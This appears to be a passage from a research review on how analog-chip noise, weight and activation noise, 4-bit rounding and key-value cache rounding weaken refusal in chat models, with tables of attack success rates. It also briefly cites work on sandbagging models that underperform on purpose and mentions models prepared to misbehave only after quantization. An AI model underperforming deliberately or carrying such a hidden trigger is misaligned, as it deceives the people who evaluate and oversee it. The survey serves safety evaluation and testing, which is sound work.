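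But a model can lose part of S without losing its refusals. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of Llama-2-7B in a straight line between the base model and the chat model, which is equivalent to running W₀ + aS with different values of a. When a was near 1, the model was as safe as the chat model, so S was evidently somewhat larger than these refusals required.

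The calculation also assumes that the errors have no consistent direction, but some hardware errors do. In the earlier example of 10,000 weights that together add 10 to the refusal margin, random errors mostly canceled. If drift instead reduced each of these weights by 10%, that alone would lower the margin by 1. Drift would also shrink the weights that favor compliance, because it scales W₀ and S down together, so the margin could rise or fall overall.

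Rounding errors can also have a consistent effect, because the weights determine them. In two of the three chat models that Kaya tested, 4-bit rounding shifted safety behavior in a definite direction, while shuffled or random errors of the same size caused almost no change on average. Reversing the sign of the actual rounding error appeared to reverse the shift. This effect could weaken refusal in one model and strengthen it in another.

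Noise can also ruin a model without erasing S. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, a random weight change as large as the one from post-training cut a model's GSM8K score from 60% to 5%. Comparing the effects of S and E on refusal does not predict this loss, because the noise also disturbs everything in W₀ that the model needs for arithmetic. The calculation for one matrix does not predict a sudden failure either, although Peng and colleagues found that refusal stayed almost constant under small random errors and then collapsed.

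## What random noise does to refusal in experiments

When researchers add random noise to a chat model's weights, refusal often holds steady up to some noise level and then collapses. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and named the steady region the "safety basin". For each model they drew a list of random Gaussian numbers, one per weight, and rescaled the list in every layer until its norm equaled the norm of that layer's weights. They then ran the model with the weights

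W + αD

where W is the original weights, D is the rescaled list and α sets the amount of noise. A negative α reverses the sign of every error.

Each model received 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard list of 520 harmful requests, at about 20 values of α, and a keyword judge counted the refusals. Close to α = 0, the models refused about as reliably as they did without noise. Beyond the edge of the basin, the attack success rate (ASR) rose almost in a single step. Llama-2-13B had a wider basin than the 7B version.

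Peng and colleagues report that general ability, unlike refusal, peaks at zero noise and declines gradually on either side. If so, small hardware errors would reduce a model's ability before they reduced its refusals, the reverse of what one would expect from the argument for concern. But they tested this on one model, with one random direction and three subjects from the MMLU knowledge test. In abstract algebra the score also peaked at α = 0.2, and in US foreign policy it was slightly better at α = 0.15 than without noise.

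### Analog errors on the same scale

Because of the rescaling, α is the relative error size of each layer, so the values calculated earlier for analog hardware are on the same scale. Noise at 2% of the largest weight corresponds to α = 0.076, and 4-bit rounding to 0.09 to 0.16. The programming noise of the 64-core phase-change chip corresponds to 0.22, or about 0.27 with a year of drift included.

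Peng and colleagues printed replies from Llama-2-7B at five points along one direction, two of them close to the chip's noise level.

| α | Simple arithmetic problem | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |
| −0.25 | Correct answer | Fluent compliance |
| 0 | Correct answer | Refusal |
| 0.25 | Called the question unclear | Refusal |
| 0.5 | Nonsense | Nonsense |

At −0.25 the model stopped refusing but could still do the arithmetic, while at 0.25 it still refused but failed the arithmetic. These are single replies, so they prove little about rates, but they do show that two errors of the same size can damage different abilities. Two chips with the same level of programming noise could differ in the same way, with one complying with a harmful request and the other failing at arithmetic.

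Noise of 0.076 is less than a third as large and is probably inside the basin. The flat floor of the basin doesn't rule out rare failures, however, because 80 requests are too few to reliably detect them. A model that refuses all 80 could still have a true failure rate of up to 3.7%, at 95% confidence.

### What happens at the edge

The keyword judge counts the nonsense at α = ±0.5 as successful attacks. It also wrongly counted some outputs from the base version of Llama-2, which had no safety training, as refusals because they repeated the safety instructions at the start of the prompt.

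Peng and colleagues checked their result with Llama Guard 2, a model judge, and with a second set of requests based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. Both checks produced a similar basin. Llama-2-7B's perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts stayed low until α passed 0.4 in either direction. Within some range of noise, then, this model seems to write fluently but no longer refuse.

The margin model explains only part of the collapse. Moving along one direction changes the size of the errors but not their pattern, so requests whose refusal margins respond alike will flip at about the same α, which could make the edge steep. Reversing the errors should then strengthen the same refusals, as it seems to have done at α = 0.25. Yet the ASR eventually rises on both sides of the basin. In the margin model, random noise of any size flips a refusal at most half the time, so an ASR near 100% in every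 direction must have another cause. One possible cause is that the judge counts incoherent text as compliance. The other is that the model's nonlinear steps consistently reduce the margin.

### How wide the basin is

Other abilities have basins too. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested refusal, general knowledge, mathematics and coding in models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. All four abilities stayed nearly constant under small noise and collapsed under larger noise. Chen and colleagues attribute the gradual decline in Peng and colleagues' results to the scoring method. A score based on answer probabilities changes with any noise, but a written answer stays correct until the noise changes the model's conclusion. The contrast between steady refusal and a gradual decline in other abilities is therefore at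 least partly due to how those abilities were scored.

Chen and colleagues published coding scores for Qwen2.5-7B at each noise level. They added noise with the same standard deviation to every weight, so comparing their results with a chip requires converting that standard deviation to a relative error size. They measured a distance of 26 between the weights of the chat model and its base model, and Wang put the relative change at 1.5%. Dividing 26 by 1.5% gives a weight norm of about 1,730. At that norm, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 has a relative error size of about 5%.

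| Standard deviation of noise | Relative error size (calculated) | Coding score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 89% |
| 0.002 | 10% | 86% |
| 0.003 | 15% | 80% |
| 0.004 | 20% | 74% |
| 0.005 | 25% | 45% |
| 0.006 | 30% | 0% |

The 64-core chip's programming noise, at 22%, is near the point where the coding score starts to drop steeply. Refusal did not change under noise up to 0.001, and mathematics and general knowledge did not change up to 0.0015. On average, Qwen's safety score stayed at 90% or more under noise of 0.003. Chen and colleagues give similar guarantees for noise of 0.01 and above, but these are hard to reconcile with a model that could no longer write working code at 0.006.

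The ability that fails first depends on the model. In Llama and Qwen, the safety basin was as wide as the general-knowledge basin, and the coding basin was narrower. In Mistral, the safety basin was much narrower than the general-knowledge basin. The argument for concern therefore fits Mistral fairly well but fits Llama and Qwen poorly.

Larger models also tolerate more noise. The basins of Qwen2.5-32B were nearly twice as wide as those of the 7B version, while the 0.5B version barely had any. Capacity is the main limit on analog chips, so the first chat models to run on them may well be small ones, which tolerate the least noise.

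Later training can also shrink the basin. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained two chat models further on 3,000 harmless examples and then measured the ASR under noise in 100 random directions. Peng and colleagues' score, the average of 100 minus the ASR over a range of noise levels, fell from 78.5 to 57.0 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 67.7 to 52.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. Without noise, the ASR rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama. A company that adapts a chat model to its own data before loading it onto an analog chip should therefore not rely on noise tests of the original model.

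### Random noise against 4-bit rounding

Liu and colleagues found no flat region in Llama-3-8B-Instruct when they added Gaussian noise to all its weights. They compared the result with 4-bit rounding, using harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard collection. They scored the replies with three judges: HarmBench's own classifier, the model judge Llama Guard 3, and a search for refusal phrases. Accuracy is the average over 11 general tasks.

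| Change to the model | Perplexity | Accuracy | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, Llama Guard | ASR, keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | 67.8% | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1 | 10.4 | 64.9% | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% |
| Weight noise, σ = 1.5 | 13.9 | 62.3% | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Weight noise, σ = 2 | 20.8 | 59.9% | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% |
| 4-bit weights | 9.0 | 65.3% | 21.0% | 18.3% | 22.8% |
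| 4-bit weights and activations | 13.9 | 56.0% | 25.7% | 37.0% | 41.3% |

Noise at σ = 1 lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and rounding the weights to 4 bits lowered it by 2.5. But rounding raised the ASR by about 10 points according to all three judges, while noise raised it by only 3 to 4. Noise also raised perplexity more than rounding did. For this model, random errors seem to weaken refusal less than rounding errors that do similar harm elsewhere. If that holds generally, 4-bit rounding is a harder test of refusal than analog noise, although Büchel and colleagues found the opposite for accuracy.

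The comparison is only suggestive. Every ASR for weight noise is a whole multiple of 1/300, which suggests 300 requests and a single draw of the noise. If the two samples are independent, the gap between 14.7% and 21.0% is then only about twice its standard error. Another draw could also have moved many margins together. Liu and colleagues found no such gap in Qwen2-7B, whose HarmBench ASR went from 29.7% to 27.7% with 4-bit weights and to 31.4% with noise at σ = 1. Equal accuracy also doesn't imply equal error size, so a firmer test needs controls with matched errors.

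The size of the noise is unclear. Liu and colleagues call it absolute Gaussian noise with scale σ but do not state the unit. The scale cannot be the plain standard deviation, because a typical weight is around 0.02 and noise of 1 would be fifty times as large. If σ is in thousandths, which is a guess, then σ = 1 is roughly 5% of a typical weight and σ = 2 roughly 10%, and both would be below the programming noise of the 64-core chip. The table cannot show how much refusal any particular chip would lose.

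At σ = 2, refusal had declined less than accuracy by one measure and more by two others. Accuracy had fallen by 12%. The share of replies that passed the HarmBench classifier had fallen by 7%, the share that passed Llama Guard by 15%, and the share with a refusal phrase by 17%. Perplexity had more than doubled, so the model was also noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

Noise can undo other trained behavior. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that adding Gaussian noise to the weights can considerably improve the scores of models that had been prompted or trained to underperform. Such underperformance, like refusal, suppresses an ability the model has, so this result supports the idea that noise can remove the suppression before it removes the ability.

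### Noise in the activations

Noise added to a model's activations imitates a chip's fast read noise and converter errors more closely than fixed noise in the weights does. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani, Miandoab and Scheutz, 2025) reports that Gaussian noise in the activations raised harmful output by as much as 27%, while step-by-step reasoning remained largely intact. This matches the argument for concern, which predicts that refusal will fail before reasoning does.

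Liu and colleagues also tested this kind of activation noise in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scaling it to the spread of the activations. At 8% noise, accuracy fell to 60.6% and the HarmBench ASR rose to 20.3%. At 10%, accuracy was 56.9% and the ASR was 25.7%. Weight noise at σ = 2 reduced accuracy about as much as 8% activation noise, but which was worse for refusal depends on the judge. The HarmBench ASR was higher with activation noise, while the ASRs from the other two judges were higher with weight noise.

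*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest effects. It studies methods that speed up a model by approximating its activations, with the weights left at full precision. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on the 520 AdvBench requests, with SmoothQuant as the rounding method.

| Change to the activations | Perplexity | ASR |
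|---|---|---|
| None | 8.05 | 0.2% |
| Smallest 10% set to zero | 8.05 | 5.0% |
| Smallest 25% set to zero | 8.09 | 28.9% |
| Smallest 50% set to zero | 8.57 | 57.1% |
| Smallest 90% set to zero | 206 | 0.0% |
| 8-bit rounding | 9.56 | 41.9% |
| 4-bit rounding | 10.35 | 55.2% |

The second and third changes barely affected perplexity, but the model stopped refusing. With the last deletion, the model produced nonsense and the attack success rate (ASR) fell to zero.

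Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to ten chat models and searched for the level that gave the highest ASR. In Llama-2-7B, the ASR rose from 1.3% to 56.7% with almost no change in perplexity. In Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 0.2% to 69.2%. They describe that model's loss of general ability as almost nil, but its perplexity rose from 8.05 to 14.79, so the model was clearly damaged. In Phi-3-mini, perplexity more than tripled. Because they picked the worst level for each model, these figures are worst cases rather than estimates of a typical error's effect. Perplexity was also their only measure of general ability, and it can miss serious losses in tasks such as arithmetic.

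The 8-bit result would be alarming for analog chips, which usually have 8-bit converters, but there is reason to doubt that rounding alone caused it. With the same range, 4-bit steps are about 17 times as wide as 8-bit steps, so the rounding error should be about 17 times as large. Zhang and colleagues report typical errors of 0.027 at 8 bits and 0.035 at 4 bits, so something other than rounding probably produced most of the 8-bit error. The activations had a standard deviation of about 0.35, so the 8-bit error is 8% of their spread, and the worst noise level for this model, 0.075, is 21%.

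Rasch and colleagues put a chip's output noise at about half a converter step. If a typical output covers a tenth of an 8-bit converter's range, or about 13 steps, that noise is 4% of the output. This is somewhat smaller than the noise in these experiments, and read noise and rounding add to it. The effect also depends on where the noise enters. Adding 10% noise to the running vector that passes from layer to layer disturbs the summed output of all the earlier layers, while adding 10% to one matrix's output disturbs only that matrix's contribution.

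Refusal was most sensitive to noise in the early layers. In the Llama models, noise in the first four layers did most of the damage, and noise in the late layers did hardly any. This doesn't necessarily mean that the early layers store refusal, because an error there passes through every later layer.

Errors that change with each use create a further risk, because every repetition of a request is a new chance for refusal to fail. With fixed programming noise and no random choice of words, a chip gives the same reply every time. If refusal has an independent 5% chance of failing on each attempt, it fails at least once in 20 attempts 64% of the time. Testing each request only once would miss most of this risk.

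### Why the results differ

The choice of requests probably explains much of the contrast between a flat basin and a steady decline. Without noise, Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 0.4% of AdvBench requests in Peng and colleagues' tests and 10.7% of HarmBench requests in Liu and colleagues' tests. HarmBench evidently contains many more requests near the model's boundary between refusing and complying. In the margin model, small noise rarely flips firm refusals but often flips narrow ones, so the same model with the same noise will show a flat basin on a test made up of firm refusals and losses from the start on a test with many narrow ones.

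The instructions that precede each request also affect the margins. Peng and colleagues used each model's default instructions, except that they gave Llama-3 the ones written for Llama-2, which tell the model to avoid harmful content. When they removed the default instructions from an older version of Mistral-7B, its basin score fell from 74 to 21. For Llama-2-7B, the same change lowered the score only from 85 to 81. A model tested with protective instructions may therefore have a much shallower basin when a customer runs it without them.

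The judges disagree most when a model breaks down. When Liu and colleagues rounded both the weights and the activations of Qwen2-7B to 4 bits, its perplexity rose from 7.6 to more than 3,000. The ASR was then 0% by the HarmBench classifier, 72% by Llama Guard and 100% by the keyword search. Even at σ = 2, where the model could still do most of the general tasks, the HarmBench ASR had fallen from 29.7% to 24.9% while the other two had risen. Peng and colleagues would conclude that such a model had lost its safety, while Zhang and colleagues, whose judge was a retrained version of the HarmBench classifier, would conclude that it had become safe again.

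The experiments also differ in how they scale the noise. Peng and colleagues scaled it to each layer, so every layer had the same relative error. Chen and Liu each used noise of one absolute size, which gives layers with small weights a larger relative error. Two experiments with the same overall error can therefore distribute it differently across the model. On a phase-change chip, the noise depends on the largest weight in each channel and on the value of each stored weight. None of these studies used the error pattern of a real chip.

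## What 4-bit rounding does to refusal

Many people run chat models on laptops and phones with weights rounded to 4 bits, so researchers have tested refusal under rounding far more often than under random noise. Their results conflict. According to *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, *Q-resafe* (2025) found that quantization consistently weakened safety. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) found that 4-bit rounding lowered the attack success rate (ASR) or left it unchanged in seven of nine models. Kadadekar found that the refusal rate changed by more than 50 percentage points in some 4-bit models and by less than 3 in others.

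Results have been mixed since at least 2024, when Hong and colleagues tested the trustworthiness of compressed models. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), that work found that 4-bit compression sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. All of these results concern ordinary rounding. A separate problem is that attackers can prepare a model that misbehaves only after someone rounds it.

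### From 8 bits down to 2

The audits found little change at 8 bits. The largest change in refusal rate that Kadadekar measured at 8 bits was 2.6 points. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, gave Qwen3-4B 300 requests from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that a model should decline. The model fulfilled 14.7% of them before 8-bit rounding and 13.3% after. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) reports no significant change in over-refusal at 8 bits in any model. The largest change was 3.6 points.

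At 4 bits, the rounding method seems to affect refusal more than the number of bits does. Kadadekar tested six models with up to about 7 billion weights in several formats. The table's Q formats come from llama.cpp, a program for running models on ordinary computers. AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to choose the rounded values. A "hidden danger" is a version whose refusal rate fell by at least 10 points while its measured text quality fell by no more than 2 points.

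| Format | Bits | Models | Largest change in refusal rate | Hidden dangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 2.6 points | 0 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 2.7 points | 0 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 56.8 points | 3 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 51.4 points | 4 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 8.2 points | 1 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 16.4 points | 1 |

AWQ and GPTQ at 4 bits did far more damage than llama.cpp's format did at 2 bits. When Claude Sonnet 4 relabeled 11,470 of the replies, it agreed with the original judge on 90%, and every case classified as a hidden danger kept that classification.

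Kadadekar's audit doesn't show whether refusal fails before general abilities such as arithmetic, because it didn't test whether the models could still solve problems. It scored only how coherent their text was and how closely it resembled reference texts. On one of these scores, Llama-3.2-1B improved by more than 8 points under both AWQ and GPTQ, the two versions that lost the most refusals. Rounding probably didn't make the model more capable. The audit does show that a developer can't use text similarity to decide whether a rounded model needs a safety test.

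In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) used a harder set of requests. They started from an existing collection, had GPT-4o estimate how likely a model was to decline each request, and removed requests with estimates below 50%. After a manual check, 1,067 remained. The table gives the share of replies that a model judge rated safe.

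| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 84.8% |
| 4-bit, AWQ | 89.5% | 83.1% |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 93.3% | 76.4% |
| 4-bit, QuIP# | 84.4% | 79.5% |
| 2-bit, QuIP# | 84.3% | 70.1% |
| 2-bit, AQLM | 89.0% | 77.9% |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama but the least safe for Mistral. Llama was also safer at 2 bits with AQLM than at 4 bits with QuIP#. Kaya reports that a later version of the study, which covers 66 rounded models, again found no method to be consistently the safest.

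Five linguists also rated replies from Llama. They considered 7.4% of the original model's replies unsafe, compared with 7.8% with QUIK at 4 bits and 13.5% with QuIP# at 2 bits. The share of safe replies fell by 11.8 percentage points at 2 bits. Only about half of that drop came from unsafe replies, and most of the rest came from gibberish or repeated text, which the raters counted separately.

With AQLM at 2 bits, Llama seems to have lost more safety knowledge than refusals. Its score on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of whether a model understands safety concepts, fell 14 points, from 73.9% to 59.8%, while its share of safe replies fell only 4 points. SafetyBench does not measure refusal. A copy of Llama that researchers had altered to remove refusal also scored 73.9%, although only 63% of its replies were safe.

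Small models can break down entirely at 4 bits. When Agnihotri and colleagues applied a basic 4-bit method to Qwen3-1.7B, the share of SORRY-Bench requests it fulfilled rose from 56.7% to 77.6%. The share it did not fulfill fell by 48%, but its scores on other abilities fell further, by 58% on mathematics and 78% on coding. The rise in compliance is probably also partly an artifact, because a check for repeated phrases marked 42% of the replies as incoherent. Since 77.6% and 42% add up to more than 119%, at least 19% of all replies must have failed this check and still counted as fulfilling the request.

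In the larger Qwen3-4B, the same rounding raised fulfillment from 14.7% to 19.0%, and AWQ lowered it to 11.0%. With 300 requests, either change could be due to chance. The model's score on a test of willingness to deceive rose from 42.7% to 53.7%, which is harder to dismiss, particularly because the model followed ordinary instructions almost as well as before. But its success on everyday user requests fell from 66.0% to 57.7%.

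Averages across models can hide changes like these. *Measurement Artifacts* reports that models refused, on average, 18.6% of XSTest's safe prompts at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But the rate rose by 22.4 points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and fell by 15.2 points in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model from the same family. Two other models also changed significantly, again in opposite directions.

A few weak models can dominate an audit, as in Prasad and Pal's study of nine models. They collected about 322,000 replies from models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six sampling temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. SmolLM3-3B, the least safe model before rounding, had the clearest loss at 4 bits, where its ASR rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. This fits the margin model, in which refusals that a model only just makes are the easiest to break. High temperature mostly made decisions less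 stable. At the highest setting, a measure of how often a model's decision changed reached 53%, even where the average ASR moved little. Rounding and temperature together did not do systematically more harm than their separate effects would suggest.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Audits disagree even about the same model, so differences between models don't explain all of the disagreement. In Kadadekar's tests, Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate fell 23 points with AWQ and 21 with GPTQ. In Kaya's tests, AWQ barely changed how often this model complied with jailbreak prompts, and GPTQ made it comply 5 points less often. Both the prompts and the rounded weights differed between the tests, since the weights AWQ and GPTQ produce depend on the software and sample text used.

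Kaya designed a study to find out whether refusal depends on the size of the rounding error or on its particular pattern. The study compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with copies rounded to 4 bits in groups of 64 weights. In the two models Kaya examined most closely, the relative error was about 9%, at the low end of the range calculated earlier for such rounding. Each original and its copy answered the same prompts, and a content judge labeled the replies.

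Each pair of models took two tests. In the forced start, the software supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests, and the model continued the reply. This measures how easily a model can stop after it has begun to comply. In the free start, the model received 400 jailbreak prompts and wrote each reply from the beginning.

Kaya first measured how much the results vary without any important change to the model. The original models gave identical replies when run twice. An 8-bit copy predicted text as well as the original but wrote a different reply to 65–93% of the forced starts, depending on the model. The judge's label changed on 3–10% of prompts, yet the overall rate of harmful replies moved by no more than 1.2 points. A changed label on a single prompt is therefore poor evidence of damage.

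At 4 bits, the churn rose to between 8% and 18.5%. Even this is not unusual for software that picks words at random. Two such runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and a run of the original disagreed with a run of the 4-bit copy on 19.4%. For this reason Kaya relied on the shift, the net change in the rate:

| Model | Harmful replies, forced start | Jailbreaks fulfilled, free start |
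|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +6.2 points | −2.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0 points | −10.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.6 points | +3.8 points |

Only two of the six shifts were statistically significant, and they were in opposite directions. Qwen2.5-3B continued a harmful reply 24.2% of the time after rounding, up from 18.0%. By Kaya's own labels, made without knowing which version had produced each reply, the increase was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. Among the pairs on which the judge's labels had differed, only the 4-bit reply was harmful in 34, and only the original model's reply was harmful in 9. Llama Guard, the second judge, gave an increase of 11 points. Rounding thus clearly made this model continue harmful replies more often, though the size of the increase is quite uncertain.

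When Qwen2.5-3B wrote the start of its own replies to the same requests, 4-bit rounding raised the share of harmful replies from 1.6% (9 requests) to 4.3% (24 requests). Refusal weakened here too, but the model still refused almost every time.

Llama-3.2-3B, by contrast, complied with fewer jailbreak prompts after 4-bit rounding. On 54 prompts only the original complied, and on 13 only the 4-bit copy did. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, but that comparison was not part of Kaya's registered plan, so it is weaker evidence than the drop in compliance. Qwen3-4B refused 8.6 points fewer of these harmless requests after rounding.

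The results for Qwen3-4B also show how a small audit can mislead. Rounding raised the model's compliance by 10 points on the first 200 jailbreak prompts. On 400 new prompts, the increase was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. Rounding may still raise compliance, since the rounded model also fulfilled 3.8 points more of the requests in SORRY-Bench. Agnihotri and colleagues measured a similar increase of 4.3 points in their version of Qwen3-4B.

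### Errors of the same size with a different pattern

A 4-bit copy runs with weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. To separate the pattern of E from its size, Kaya built full-precision models with altered versions of this error:

- The mirrored error reverses every sign, which gives W − E.
- A shuffled error moves the values of E to different weights within the same group of 64.
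- A Gaussian error replaces E with random numbers and gives every row of the matrix the same error norm as before.
- A scaled error multiplies E by ½ or 2.

Kaya also added the unaltered E to a full-precision model. This closely reproduced both shifts, so they came from the weights, not from the software that runs 4-bit models. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies and Llama-3.2-3B's rate of fulfilled jailbreaks.

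| Error | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half size | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random errors averaged +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, and neither average is distinguishable from zero. Most of the table fits a simple approximation in which the effects of small weight errors on the compliance rate add up, as their effects on the refusal margin do. Under this approximation, doubling the errors doubles the change in compliance, reversing them reverses the change, and the effects of random errors average out over many draws.

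For Llama, this predicts a change of −5.2 points when the error is halved and −20.6 when it is doubled, reasonably close to the −5.8 and −17.8 that Kaya measured. The prediction is worse for the mirrored error, at +10.3 compared with a measured +3.7. Part of the change apparently does not reverse when the error's sign is reversed. Averaging the actual and mirrored results puts that part at −3.3 points, but its 95% interval just reaches zero, so it may not be real. If it is real, it would not average out over many random errors.

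Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error, and the mirrored and scaled versions support this. They don't show that rounding errors are more dangerous than random ones in general. A random error also has a specific pattern, and under the approximation above, its effect would grow when scaled and reverse when mirrored. The six random results have a standard deviation of 2.1 points for Qwen and 5.0 for Llama, which puts actual rounding 2.8 standard deviations from the random average for Qwen but only 1.8 for Llama. With only six random results for comparison, the Llama shift could easily be one that random errors sometimes produce.

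The case that rounding has a special effect is stronger for Qwen. AWQ and rounding in smaller groups also made Qwen continue more harmful replies, by 4.8 and 4.1 points respectively. In Llama, compliance fell by 5.2 points with GPTQ and by 16.0 points with MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, but barely changed with AWQ or Q4_K_M.

Q4_K_M did not shift Qwen either, which agrees with the small changes Kadadekar found for this format. Q4_K_M uses about 5 bits per weight, counting the scales it stores. Rounding in groups of 32 used as many bits and still shifted Qwen, so the extra bits do not explain why Q4_K_M didn't.

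### Measurements that failed to predict the shifts

Kaya found that likelihood, the probability that a rounded model assigns to the original's harmless replies, could not replace a safety test for finding damaged refusals. MXFP4 made the average token about 23% less probable in Qwen, more than any other format Kaya included in the analysis, but did not increase harmful replies in the forced start. In Llama, a half-size error made the average token only about 0.5% less probable, yet the model's jailbreak compliance rate fell by 5.8 points.

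The random errors also lowered Llama's per-token likelihood more than rounding did (6–7% compared with 4%), but they changed refusal less on average. Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they compared Gaussian noise with 4-bit rounding.

Examining the model's activations did not help much more. In Qwen's forced start, rounding reduced the component of the activations along the refusal direction, as expected in a model that refuses less. But some of the other errors reduced it almost as much without making Qwen more compliant. Kadadekar found that the refusal directions before and after rounding had a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every model tested, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Rounding apparently leaves the direction nearly unchanged but alters how strongly particular prompts activate it, or how the later layers respond to it.

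Kaya did not run a task benchmark, so the study cannot show whether arithmetic or coding would have changed before refusal. The study also tested only three models, all with 3 to 4 billion weights, and larger ones may be more stable. In the main tests, each model gave one reply of at most 128 tokens per prompt, always choosing the most probable token. Only the forced-start test has human labels, all from Kaya. The main judge was itself a 4-bit Qwen model.

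### Every chip is one draw

Programming noise on an analog chip resembles Kaya's Gaussian errors more than rounding. If it affects refusal in the same way, the average change over many chips should be close to zero, and a company that tested a large batch might find no loss of refusals. But each user has one chip, with one fixed set of errors, and single random draws lowered Llama's compliance by as much as 7.3 points and raised it by as much as 6.5.

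Suppose that the change in jailbreak compliance varies between chips as a Gaussian centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points, as in Llama's six random draws. About 23 chips in a thousand would then comply with jailbreaks at least 10 points more often than the model the developer tested. For Qwen, with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, such a chip would be extremely rare. Both estimates are rough, because six draws determine a standard deviation poorly and some of the variation comes from the limited number of prompts.

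The errors on a real chip could also be larger. Kaya's errors had a relative size of about 9%, compared with the 22% calculated earlier for the programming noise of the 64-core chip. If the effect grew in proportion to the errors, Llama's standard deviation would rise to about 12 points. That is a large extrapolation, especially since noise of this size already noticeably harms coding in a 7-billion-weight model. The errors are also distributed differently, because Kaya gave all the weights in a row the same noise level, while noise on a phase-change chip depends on each weight's value.

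Chips with 16 conductance levels would all share the same rounding error, and each would add its own programming noise. With the rounding that Kaya tested, Llama-3.2-3B would have a baseline about 10 points less compliant with jailbreaks than the original model, and individual chips would vary around that level. Qwen2.5-3B would have a higher baseline rate of harmful replies after a forced start. A developer can measure the effect of the shared rounding error on a digital computer before making any chips.

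### Rounding the attention cache

Rounding can also weaken refusal when every weight is exact. For each token, a language model computes two vectors per layer, a key and a value, and stores them in memory in the key-value cache. When the model processes a later token, attention compares that token with the stored keys to determine how much of each value to use. The cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, so some systems round the numbers in it.

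*Alignment Collapse* tested this on eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights and reports the share of each original model's refusals that turned into compliance. The table shows the results for five of the models on AdvBench. "Onset" is the precision at which refusal began to collapse as the number of bits fell.

| Model | Onset | Refusals lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 bits | 90.3% at 4 bits |
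| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | 15.2% at 4 bits |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | 51.6% at 3 bits |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 bits | 58.1% at 2 bits |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | 91.8% at 2 bits |

The models lost abilities in different orders. Mistral lost refusals while its perplexity hardly rose, which fits the argument for concern. Qwen broke down altogether at 6 bits, where its perplexity was 1,803 times the original value and its instruction-following score had dropped from 69.5% to 16.8%. Llama lost general ability first. At 3 bits, its perplexity had reached 31, a sign of serious damage, but it had lost only 1.7% of its refusals.

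A model that loses refusals can also refuse more safe requests. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B could no longer tell safe XSTest prompts from unsafe ones. It complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts that it had refused before, and it refused 85.2% of the safe ones, up from 2.0%.

The paper attributes much of the variation to the use of one rounding scale for all the numbers in a vector, called channels. The channel with the widest range then sets the step between levels. Four bits give 16 levels, and so 15 steps. If the widest channel spans 150 units, each step is 10 units, and a channel that spans only 5 units may round to the same value every time. Rounding weakens refusal if refusal depends on such narrow channels.

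Giving each channel its own scale removes most of the error in the narrow ones. If R is the widest range and R_c is the range of a channel that refusal depends on, the share of the average squared rounding error that separate scales remove is

1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

This is 99% for channels a tenth as wide as the widest, and zero for the widest channels themselves. *Alignment Collapse* tested the idea by rounding only the layer where rounding did the most harm. Separate scales prevented all of the refusal loss in Gemma but only 54.5% in Qwen2.5-7B, where the channels important for refusal apparently overlap with the wide ones.

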